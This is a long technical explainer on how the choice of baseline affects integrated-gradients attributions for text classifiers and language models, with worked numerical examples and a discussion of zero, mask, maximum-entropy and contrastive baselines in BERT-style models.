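# Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients on text

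## What is a baseline, and why does integrated gradients need one?

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network by dividing the credit for that output among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Each part's share is its attribution, which can be positive or negative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method.

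Integrated gradients explains the difference between a model's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input, called the baseline, which the user has to supply. For a photograph, the usual baseline is a black image. Text has no equally obvious choice, so people who apply the method to language models have used vectors of zeros, padding, mask tokens, average embeddings and randomly drawn text. These baselines can produce different explanations of the same prediction.

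### Why the gradient alone is not enough

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on those lists. A classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative computes one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number. A final step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

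An attribution method explains one number, which the user can choose to be the probability of a class, its logit, or the difference between two logits. In *Beyond Attention*, Nelson (2026) used the difference for a model that distinguishes patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by their gut microbes, so positive attributions counted towards disease and negative ones towards health. We call the chosen number F.

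The gradient lists how fast F changes as each number in the input changes slightly. It is a natural starting point for measuring importance because it is the closest thing a network has to the coefficients of a linear model, in which each feature contributes exactly its coefficient times its value. The method called gradient times input multiplies the gradient at the actual input by the input's embedding.

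The trouble is that F can go flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Yet f depends only on x, and would be 0 if x were 0. For example, x could be the amount of praise in a review, and f a classifier's score. When x is above 1, slightly more or less praise doesn't change the score, so the gradient attributes none of the score to the praise.

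Real networks flatten in the same way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually blended a baseline image into a photograph and plotted an image classifier's output along the way. The output for the correct class rose early and then barely moved. Softmax adds some flatness too. With two classes, the slope of a probability p with respect to the gap between the logits is p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

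The gradient lacks a comparison. To say that praise mattered, one has to say what the review would have contained instead. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that people assign blame the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) uses the analogy of a car's speed, which has meaning only relative to a reference object, even if everyone silently assumes the road.

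### The formula and the sum

Write x for the input and x′ for the baseline. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the gradient over all the points on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each number has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i indexes one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the total rise in f.

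Software usually replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With m = 5, the attribution in the example is 0.8, and with m = 25 it is 0.96. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, where the slope is zero, so the attribution is 0. This last case is gradient times input, which *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes is equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. Gradient times input has no explicit baseline, but it implicitly uses zero, because (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in the formula equals xᵢ only if x′ᵢ is zero.

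For text, x is the whole set of embeddings, and a token's score is usually the sum of the attributions over its embedding dimensions.

The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the path, the rate at which F changes is the sum of each gradient entry times the difference between the input and the baseline in that coordinate. Integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change in F. Some presentations give up completeness for readability. For example, the Captum tutorial *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)* divides the token scores by their norm before displaying them, so they no longer sum to the difference in output.

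Completeness can also be used to check whether m is large enough. The user compares the sum of the attributions with the difference between the model's outputs on the input and the baseline. If the two don't match, m should be larger. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Later language models seem to need step counts towards the upper end of these ranges. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps and settled on 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.

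Common software uses fewer steps by default. Captum, an open-source implementation, uses 50, according to the *Integrated Gradients* page of its manual, though its summation rule is more refined than the one above. It also uses a baseline of zeros if the user gives none, so someone who keeps the default settings has chosen a baseline, perhaps without noticing.

### What the axioms fix

Completeness is one of a set of axioms with which Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method:

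- **Sensitivity:** if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Gradient times input fails this at x = 2.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however different their wiring.
- **Dummy:** a feature on which F does not depend gets zero.
- **Linearity:** the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions.
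- **Symmetry:** two features that are interchangeable in F, and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal attributions.

The 2017 paper also argued that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a path from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim is false as stated. The argument relied on a theorem about cost sharing, where more demand never lowers the total cost. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so methods using paths that double back can also satisfy the axioms, even though they lie outside the class the theorem describes. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if F never falls on the way from baseline to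 input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) builds on the same axiom.

The original paper acknowledged that another method, Shapley–Shubik, also satisfies the axioms behind integrated gradients if attributions can be averaged over several paths from the baseline to the input. For F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients credits the whole output to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues called the preference between these results somewhat subjective.

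This dispute doesn't affect the choice of baseline, though, because these axioms all assume that x′ has already been chosen.

### One prediction, four baselines

Suppose each token's embedding is a single number, and a model takes two tokens and computes F = x₁·x₂. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁.

With the baseline (0, 0), the path is (2α, 3α). Along this path, x₁ increases by 2 while x₂ averages 1.5, so the first token gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. x₂ increases by 3 while x₁ averages 1, so the second token gets 3 × 1 = 3. The total is 6, which equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, 6 − 0.

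With a baseline of (1, 1), the path is (1 + α, 1 + 2α). Along this path, x₂ averages 2 and x₁ increases by 1, so the first token's attribution is 1 × 2 = 2. Similarly, x₁ averages 1.5 and x₂ increases by 2, so the second token's attribution is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The attributions sum to 5, which equals the change in F from 1 at the baseline to 6 at the input, so completeness holds again.

With (2, 0) as the baseline, x₁ doesn't change, so its attribution is 0, while x₂ increases by 3 with x₁ fixed at 2, so its attribution is 6. With (0, 3) as the baseline, x₁ increases by 2 with x₂ fixed at 3, so x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets 0.

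| Baseline | F at baseline | Change in F | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Gradient times input, for comparison, gives each token 6. That makes 12, twice the output.

The token ranking reverses between the last two rows, even though the function, input and output are the same. Three of the four baselines also have an output of 0, so a user whose only requirement is a baseline that scores zero could get a tie, a higher attribution for the first token or a higher attribution for the second.

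None of these rows is wrong, because each answers a different question. With the baseline (2, 0), the attributions measure what the second token added once the first was in place. With (0, 3), they measure what the first added once the second was in place, and with (0, 0), what happened as both grew together from zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts this as a possible advantage of the method, since an explicit baseline specifies the question. This helps only if the user knows what that question is, which is much harder to see with a thousand-dimensional embedding than with two small numbers.

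The zeros in the table occur because the formula multiplies by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). A feature that equals its baseline value therefore always gets an attribution of zero, however the model uses it. In the third row, the first token gets zero even though F would drop from 6 to 0 if that token's value were 0.

Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example in which a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal, and a model correctly predicts high risk. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction. Lundstrom and colleagues make the same point using an image of a blackbird and a black baseline image.

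Sometimes the user wants part of the input to get zero attribution. In Nelson's microbe model, each token's embedding is the sum of a species part and an abundance part. Nelson's baseline keeps the species and sets the abundance to zero, so the species part gets zero attribution by construction, even though it enters every calculation the model makes. The Captum tutorial's baseline similarly keeps the markers that open, divide and close the text. The example scores for *Transformers Interpret*, a software package for explaining text models, fit this pattern. For the sentence "I love you, I like you", "love" gets 0.78 and the opening and closing markers get exactly 0.0. The classifier could still be using the markers despite those zeros.

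### Why completeness cannot choose the baseline

All four rows of the table pass the completeness check because the theorem holds for every baseline. The check detects only numerical error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the summed attributions and the change in output is exactly the error in approximating the path integral.

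A smaller gap means that fewer steps will do, but it isn't enough reason to prefer a baseline, since more steps can shrink the other baseline's gap too. In preliminary runs, Nelson got much smaller gaps with the species-preserving baseline than with zeros at the same settings, and took this as a sign that the path was both easier to integrate and a better match for how the model builds its tokens. The proof supports only the conclusion that the path was easier to integrate. In some cases, the check can't even show whether the steps were fine enough. *IG-Lens* (2026) credits each step with the change in output observed across it, so its attributions add up perfectly for any number of steps.

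*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) used integrated gradients to explain how uncertain a language model was, on a scale from 0 to 1, about answers to medical questions. In four synthetic cases with a zero baseline, sampling more points hardly changed the ranking of tokens (a median correlation of 0.98), yet the attributions missed the total they should have reached by a median of 0.64. The stable ranking therefore didn't show that the values were accurate. A small gap between the sum of the attributions and the expected total wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, because errors in individual attributions can cancel.

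Their other finding bears more directly on baselines. In one case, adding a test result to the prompt lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To explain that drop, they used the prompt without the result as the baseline, but first had to align it with the longer prompt, position by position. The model's uncertainty on the full prompt was 0.003 higher than on the aligned baseline. The attributions added up to that increase with an error of about 0.00001, so the arithmetic was right, but they no longer explained the original drop. Running the model on the baseline prompt before and after the alignment was enough to expose the problem, without computing any attributions.

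## What would a neutral input mean for text?

Completeness holds for every baseline, so users need another reason to choose one. The usual advice is to pick a neutral input, and Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that most networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral. This advice is hard to follow for text because an input can be neutral in one sense and far from neutral in another. "Neutral" can describe the model's output, the input's content, its similarity to the training data, or the position of its embeddings among those of real words.

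### Why a black image seems natural

A black image is close to neutral in every way. It is a valid input to an image classifier, people see nothing in it, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that image models give it a score near zero. A pixel's value measures light, so zero means no light, and the straight path from black to a photograph consists of darker versions of that photograph, each of which someone could have taken in dimmer light.

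Tokens have no scale of intensity. Training sets the coordinates of each embedding to suit the model's task, and the all-zero embedding is not a word with its meaning removed. The point halfway between zero and the embedding of "good" usually doesn't correspond to any word.

Zero can mean absence when a model represents each text as a list of named features instead of embeddings. Potts uses a baseline of zeros for a sentiment classifier of this kind, where a row of zeros describes a text that has none of the features.

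Even for images, black isn't always a neutral baseline. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, point out that zero in a medical scan may represent air, which is a finding like any other. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of random noise also contains no objects, though they say black may show edges more cleanly.

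Choosing a baseline raises the problem of missingness, or how to represent the absence of a feature. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that integrated gradients comes from a theory of cooperative games, in which a player can stay out of a coalition. But a network needs a value for every input number, so some value has to stand in for absence, and that value may already mean something.

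In the blood-sugar example, a reading of zero means that the patient is dying, not that the reading is missing. A baseline of zeros therefore compares a healthy patient with a dying one, and the healthy reading would probably get a negative attribution for lowering the risk, as if the model had treated it as a sign of low risk.

Deleting a word makes it truly absent from the text, but integrated gradients can't use the shorter text as a baseline. The method subtracts the baseline from the input position by position, so both need the same number of tokens, and something has to fill the missing word's place.

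### Three neutral outputs

The most common requirement is that the model's output F be near zero at the baseline. The attributions then add up to approximately F(x), so a reader can interpret them without referring to the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) still gives this as the criterion for text, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses it to justify choosing mask tokens over padding.

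Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, ask for something else, a baseline at which the model's prediction has high entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Here p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, H reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has a probability of 0.5.

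With a thousand classes, an even spread has maximum entropy and also gives each class a near-zero score, 0.001. That may be why the two requirements seemed interchangeable for image classifiers. With two classes they conflict, because a probability of zero for one class means certainty about the other.

A third candidate is the average prediction. Liu and Avci trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and 9.7% of its training comments were toxic. Without any information about a comment, the best estimate of the probability that it is toxic would be about 0.097. The entropy of that prediction is 0.46 bits, less than half the maximum.

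These differences change how much there is to explain. Before Liu and Avci corrected it, the classifier gave the sentence "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915.

| Requirement for the baseline | Toxicity probability at the baseline | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Output near zero | 0 | 0.915 |
| Output equal to the average | 0.097 | 0.818 |
| Output at maximum entropy | 0.5 | 0.415 |

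The meaning of a near-zero output also depends on the choice of F. If F is the difference between the two logits instead of the probability, F = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so a near-zero output means near-maximum entropy. The average prediction of 0.097 corresponds to a logit difference of about −2.2, and a probability of exactly zero corresponds to no finite difference.

Of the three, the average prediction best fits the idea of a model that has no information, but it can be hard to find an input that produces it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes this point about Shapley values, which are attributions that often use the average output as their reference. They explain why the model gave this output rather than its average output, but there may be no possible input that produces the average. A confident toxicity classifier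 might score nearly every real comment close to 0 or 1, and hardly any at 0.097.

### Neutral scores and neutral content

Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to contain no signal at all, in addition to producing one of these outputs. Otherwise, someone could alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly until an image classifier's score for "elephant" is zero, then use it as the baseline for a photograph of an elephant. This baseline passes the near-zero test, but the attributions may reflect the altered microscope as well as the elephant.

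Ordinary text can produce the same problem without careful tampering. A sentiment classifier could give "The acting was superb and the plot was awful" a probability of exactly 0.5, because two strong signals cancel. If that sentence were the baseline and the review under study also had "superb" in the fourth position, the word would get an attribution of zero.

Even a bland sentence such as "The film lasts two hours" has content, since it mentions a film and gives a length that the model may associate with good or bad reviews. A neutral sentence also does not necessarily leave the model undecided. Potts's classifier has negative, neutral and positive classes, and a perfect version would be certain that this sentence is neutral. The entropy of its prediction would be near zero, far below the three-class maximum of 1.58 bits.

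A sentence that people find bland can also get a score far from neutral. "I am gay" contains no insult, but Liu and Avci's uncorrected classifier scored it at 0.915. Users often use attributions to find such biases, so they can't assume in advance that the model will score a harmless sentence as harmless.

What about a text with no words? Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, explained systems that answer questions about images and tables. Their baseline was an empty question, made of padding, with the image or table left in place. They describe the path from baseline to input as a movement from uncertainty to certainty, but their own results show that the models were often far from uncertain at the start:

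- The image system answered 61.1% of questions correctly. With empty questions it kept 44.3% of that accuracy, so it still got about 27% right from the image alone.
- The table system answers by choosing a sequence of operations, and it had default sequences for particular kinds of table. For medal tables, its default skipped the last row, which usually holds the totals. On average, 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched the default for the same table.

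An empty question is a sensible baseline here because it isolates what the question added to the image or table, although it doesn't produce a neutral output. For the image system, Mudrakarta and colleagues excluded the cases where emptying the question didn't change the top answer, since there was little to attribute. That is reasonable, but it also removes the cases where the model relied least on the question.

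A neutral input is easier to define for essay scoring. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) uses a baseline of zeros because an empty essay should score 0 under the marking rules. If the model also gives this baseline a score of 0, the attributions sum to the essay's whole mark. The marking rules don't guarantee that it will, so the user still has to check the model's score for vectors of zeros.

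### Inputs the model can read

That check matters because vectors of zeros do not correspond to any text, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged when they recommended them. When an input is unlike anything in a model's training data, the output may reflect arbitrary quirks of the network more than how the model handles missing words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) prioritizes the requirement that the model has learned to treat the baseline as an absence of information. It describes a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring masked tokens at every position, so the mask token has come to mean that a position holds no information. The paper argues that models that predict the next token have no trained equivalent, because they never learned to treat zeros or padding as absence.

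This is a strong argument for using the mask as an endpoint in that kind of model. The paper also describes the whole path as states the model trained on, which seems too strong. Between the endpoints, the model receives blends of a mask and a word, but during masked training it ordinarily receives one or the other.

An input can be familiar to a language model and still carry content. The sentence "The film lasts two hours" is much more familiar to the model than vectors of zeros, but it also contains much more information about films.

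The last requirement is that the baseline's embedding should be equally close to every word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, accepts the black image as a natural baseline but sees no such guarantee for text, because the embedding of a padding token could lie very close to a word with a specific meaning. The attributions would then compare the input with that word. Enguehard prefers the mask token because it is trained to replace any word, which ideally makes it equally close to all words.

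A baseline can't be expected to be exactly the same distance from every token embedding. In a plane, three points generally have one point at equal distance from all of them, the centre of the circle through them, but a fourth point usually falls off that circle. In d dimensions, the limit is generally d + 1 points, and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens with 768-dimensional embeddings far exceeds it. Equal distance wouldn't guarantee a neutral output either, since a model can give any output at the point midway between "superb" and "awful".

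### The maximum entropy baseline

Faced with these conflicts, one could pick a single requirement and enforce it. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, does this for the output. Tan distinguishes baselines that are uninformative for people, for the data and for the model. A black image tells people nothing, but it is decisive for a network that sorts black images from white ones. Averages of training images are uninformative relative to the data. Tan wanted a baseline that leaves the model itself undecided, and defined it as the input with the highest entropy:

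x′ = argmaxₓ H(softmax(f(x)))

Here f(x) stands for the model's logits. To find x′, one starts from some input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the entropy. A single search per model is enough, because the result doesn't depend on the input being explained.

Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tables in which only certain features determined the label, so the right explanation was known. Tan tried every baseline value in the valid range, using the same value for all features. The attributions were closest to the right explanation near the value where the entropy peaked.

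Nobody knows the right explanation for handwritten digits, so Tan used a weighted vote of 17 explanation methods instead. In two networks, the baseline that agreed best with the vote almost coincided with the entropy peak, which was near zero. Tan then trained two more networks whose entropy peaked well away from zero. The best baselines moved in the same direction, though they weren't exactly at the peak. This suggests that zero works well in some networks only because their predictions happen to be most uncertain there.

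A third test is less convincing because both its replacement values and its measure assumed the definition of absence that it was supposed to evaluate. Tan replaced the pixels that had positive attributions with values from the maximum entropy baseline and measured how much the entropy rose. In one digit network, the average rise was 0.321 for the maximum entropy baseline, 0.272 for zeros and 0.274 for an average of training data.

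None of these experiments used text. The formula applies to any classifier with a softmax, but the argument for it is weaker when the input is a sequence of embeddings.

The main difficulty is that many inputs maximize the entropy. With two classes, the entropy is highest wherever the two logits are equal, which is a single condition on the whole input. A text of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 numbers, so the inputs that meet this condition typically form a surface with 15,359 dimensions. The mixed review about superb acting and an awful plot could lie on that surface, and so could many meaningless vectors. Which point the search finds depends on where it starts.

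Tan's simpler version, in which all pixels share one value, avoids this by searching along a line. The closest equivalent for text would repeat one embedding at every position, which still leaves 768 numbers to choose. If the same repeated embedding gives a neutral output at 10 tokens but not at 50, each text length would also need its own search. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) also looks for baselines that give a neutral output. For a network with several layers, it finds many and uses them all at once.

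The search could also produce the sort of baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about, an adversarial example. People make adversarial examples in the same way, by adjusting an input until the output takes a chosen value.

Finally, a model that knows nothing about an input should predict the class base rates, which can differ from the even spread of an undecided model. For the toxicity classifier, maximum entropy means treating a comment as five times more likely to be toxic than the average comment. The argument works better for balanced classes, such as Tan's ten digits, where the base rates are also roughly even.

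### Choosing a contrast instead

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) give up the search for a neutral input, although Taly had also worked on the original integrated gradients paper. In their view, an attribution explains why a model produced one output rather than another, and the reference input determines the output used for comparison. They draw on psychology research suggesting that people explain surprising events by comparing them with normal ones. If grading software gives a student a B+, for example, the useful comparison is with work that got an A− rather than with everyone's work.

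They demonstrate this with a loan model that rejected an applicant with a high income and a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When the comparison was with accepted applicants only, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first both times, but the narrower comparison revealed three factors that the broader one had hidden.

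Merrick and Taly used Shapley values on a model with five features, but their point about references applies equally to integrated gradients, because it also explains the difference between two outputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise assumes that people who ask for an explanation have a contrasting outcome in mind, and treats different reference distributions as right for different questions. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a variant that draws each input's references from counterfactuals, altered versions of that input that lead to another outcome.

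On this view a contrasting sentence is a legitimate baseline even though it is full of content. Liu and Avci's uncorrected classifier provides a pair: it scored "I am gay" at 0.915 and "I am straight" at 0.085. Two baselines for the first sentence would answer two questions:

- **"I am straight":** why does the model find this comment more toxic than the same comment from a straight person? The attributions add up to 0.830, and all of it goes to "gay", because the other words are the same in both sentences.
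- **Three padding tokens:** why does the model find this comment more toxic than a row of padding? "I" and "am" can now get a share too, and the total depends on how the model scores the padding.

If the input and baseline differ by only one word, integrated gradients adds nothing beyond running the model on both and subtracting the outputs. It becomes useful when several words differ and the user wants to know how much each contributed to the change in output.

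A freely chosen contrast can mislead. With "You are gay" as the baseline, the word "gay" would get an attribution of exactly zero, however strongly the classifier reacts to it. Readers can learn little from this kind of attribution unless they see the baseline next to it.

Medical data provides the most developed example of contrasting baselines. Geiger and colleagues studied cases where the sign of disease is the absence of something, such as the normal pressure signal in a recording from the oesophagus. A baseline of zeros also lacks that signal, so integrated gradients gives its absence no attribution. Absence can matter in text too, as when a job reference is damning because of what it leaves out.

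Geiger and colleagues generate a healthy version of each patient's own data to use as the baseline. A generative network reconstructs the recording or scan, and an optimiser then adjusts the network's encoding of it until the classifier labels the result normal with high confidence. On three medical datasets, they report better attributions with this baseline than with zeros, ones, blurring, noise or sampled training data. Some of the advantage may come from the tests, which removed important pixels in five ways. Three of these replaced the pixels with values from real or generated healthy examples.

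Comparable work on text seems rare. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why a language model predicts one word instead of another, but its contrast is between outputs, which determines F but not the baseline. A user could therefore also choose a second text as the baseline, and explain the model's preference for one word over another relative to that text. Achara and colleagues came closer with their medical prompts. Their baseline was the same prompt without a test result, although aligning the two prompts spoiled the comparison.

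Words in the input and baseline can be misaligned even when both sentences are very short. If the input is "The plot is not good" and the baseline is "The plot is good", integrated gradients compares "not" with "good", and "good" with an empty position at the end. The attribution for "not" then mixes the effect of adding one word with the effect of moving another. The user can avoid this by leaving a gap before "good" in the baseline, so that "good" lines up with itself and gets zero attribution. But a token has to fill that gap, and it should stand for no word, so even a contrasting baseline may need a neutral token.

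## What happens when the baseline is a zero vector or an average embedding?

A user who needs a baseline vector that stands for no word can compute one instead of looking it up in the embedding table. The two common choices are a vector of zeros and the average of all the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. Their effect depends heavily on the model's first few operations, especially whether it rescales its input first.

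### The argument for zeros

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a zero vector as the baseline for text because, they wrote, training tends to leave unimportant words with small norms. The norm of an embedding is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. By that reasoning, a word with no importance would have an embedding of length zero.

A zero-vector baseline suits the text models tested in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks". One was a question classifier built on a convolutional network, which starts by multiplying the coordinates of neighbouring embeddings by learned weights and adding up the products. Halving an embedding halves its contribution to that sum, and a zero vector contributes nothing. The other was a translation system built on an LSTM, a network that reads tokens one at a time. Its baseline zeroed every embedding except those of the start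 and end markers.

Research on older word embeddings also supports the argument. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) cites work on word2vec, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In word2vec, a vector's norm reflects the word's importance, and simply adding up the word vectors gives a good summary of a sentence.

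Most current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to update each token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors. The best evidence on embedding norms in transformers comes from BERT, a 2018 model trained to predict masked words.

### Do unimportant words have short embeddings?

*On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured BERT's word embeddings and grouped the words by how often they occur in Wikipedia.

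| Frequency rank | Average norm | Average distance to the three nearest embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Above 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

If common words such as "the" and "of" are the unimportant ones, then unimportant words do tend to have shorter embeddings, but no group of words has embeddings with a length near zero. The embeddings of the 100 most common words are still about two thirds as long as those of rare words, and on average they are closer to their nearest neighbours than to the zero vector. Extending the trend to a length of zero therefore goes far beyond the data.

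Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, and it can reverse the meaning of a review. BERT learns its embeddings mostly from general text, before anyone has chosen a task such as sentiment classification, so their norms are a weak guide to which words matter for that task.

A token can even have a long embedding because it never appears in the training text. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, under some assumptions, the best embedding for such a token can be extremely far from zero.

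Training also doesn't fully determine the embeddings. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) compared final embeddings with their random initial vectors. Only the 100 or so most common words had lost all correlation with those vectors, while rarer words, which make up most of a vocabulary, kept traces of them.

Other studies measured vectors from deeper layers, where each word's vector depends on its context, and got conflicting results. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) cites one study that found a positive correlation between the norms of BERT's vectors and word frequency, and another that found a negative one. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that a multilingual version of BERT places rare words near zero and frequent words far from it, the reverse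 of the pattern in English BERT. These studies don't test input embeddings directly, but their results make it seem unlikely that short vectors generally correspond to unimportant words.

BERT does seem to discount common words, though by other means. Attention transforms each token's vector before mixing it into the others, and *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) found that the transformed vectors tend to be longer for rarer words, with a rank correlation of 0.75. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT also mixes more context into the vectors of common words, so less of the original word remains. Smaller versions of BERT didn't show this pattern. They suggest that BERT may be unable to encode importance in the norm because layer normalisation keeps resetting it.

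In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline to a BERT model that answers questions about a passage. They saw no clear pattern in the attributions and speculated that this was mainly because zeros don't suit word embeddings, but they didn't repeat the test with another baseline. For their own explanation method, they trained a replacement vector rather than assume that a zero vector carries no information. They trained it to stand in for as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same.

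### A zero baseline in the input layer

BERT's input layer shows more precisely what can go wrong. For each token, BERT adds up three embeddings: one for the word, one for its position in the text, and one for the segment, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts. It then applies layer normalisation to the sum y:

LN(y) = γ × (y − m) / s + β

Here m is the average of the numbers in y, and s is their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε added to the variance to avoid division by zero. The model learns the vectors γ and β, which are the same for every token. Dividing by s removes the length of y, the property the 2017 argument relied on. Shrinking the word embedding therefore gives the position and segment embeddings a larger share of the normalised vector, rather than making the whole input small.

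Suppose embeddings have four numbers, and ignore the segment, γ, β and ε. Let the word embedding be (6, 0, 0, −6) and the position embedding (1, 1, −1, −1). Their sum is (7, 1, −1, −7), with a standard deviation of 5. A user who asks for a zero baseline could scale down only the word embedding, or the whole sum:

| α | Normalised vector if only the word is scaled | Normalised vector if the whole sum is scaled |
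|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.40, 0.20, −0.20, −1.40) | (1.40, 0.20, −0.20, −1.40) |
| 0.5 | (1.37, 0.34, −0.34, −1.37) | (1.40, 0.20, −0.20, −1.40) |
| 0.1 | (1.20, 0.75, −0.75, −1.20) | (1.40, 0.20, −0.20, −1.40) |
| 0 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Scaling only the word embedding gradually changes the vector from a mixture of word and position to position alone. Kobayashi and colleagues show that a normalised sum splits exactly into one part per term, each divided by the same s. The position embedding contributes a fifth of its values at α = 1, where s is 5, and all of them at α = 0, where s is 1, so removing the word makes the position signal five times as strong.

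This baseline is therefore a row of amplified position embeddings without words, an input that BERT never received in training. It is still reasonable for measuring what the words contributed once the positions were in place. The position embeddings get no attribution because they are the same at both ends of the path.

Zeroing the whole sum of word, position and segment embeddings also removes word order from the baseline. When β is included, every token becomes the same vector β, so the model receives identical vectors at every position. The attributions then cover the joint contribution of words, positions and segments.

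The user could also scale the vectors after the input normalisation. This gives a third baseline, because the zero vector at that point generally differs from β. "Zero baseline" can mean any of the three, so a published attribution is hard to interpret unless its authors report which vectors they set to zero.

The choice can greatly affect comparisons with gradient times input. Suppose F is the first number of the normalised vector. If only the word embedding is scaled, F rises from 1 to 1.4, so integrated gradients gives the word a score of 0.4. Gradient times input gives the word 0.024 and the position embedding −0.024. These two scores cancel because scaling both embeddings together leaves F unchanged. In BERT, each token's word, position and segment scores also cancel, apart from the effect of ε.

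### Scaling the whole sum

The last column of the table shows a vector that stays the same along almost the whole path. The smallest example is the pair (3α, α). Its average is 2α, so subtracting the average gives (α, −α). Dividing by the standard deviation, α, gives (1, −1) for every α above 0. At α = 0, the result is (0, 0).

The constant ε turns this jump into a very steep slope, because the first number becomes α/√(α² + ε). With ε = 10⁻¹², BERT's usual setting, that number is still 0.9999995 at α = 0.001 and falls to 0.71 only at α = 0.000001.

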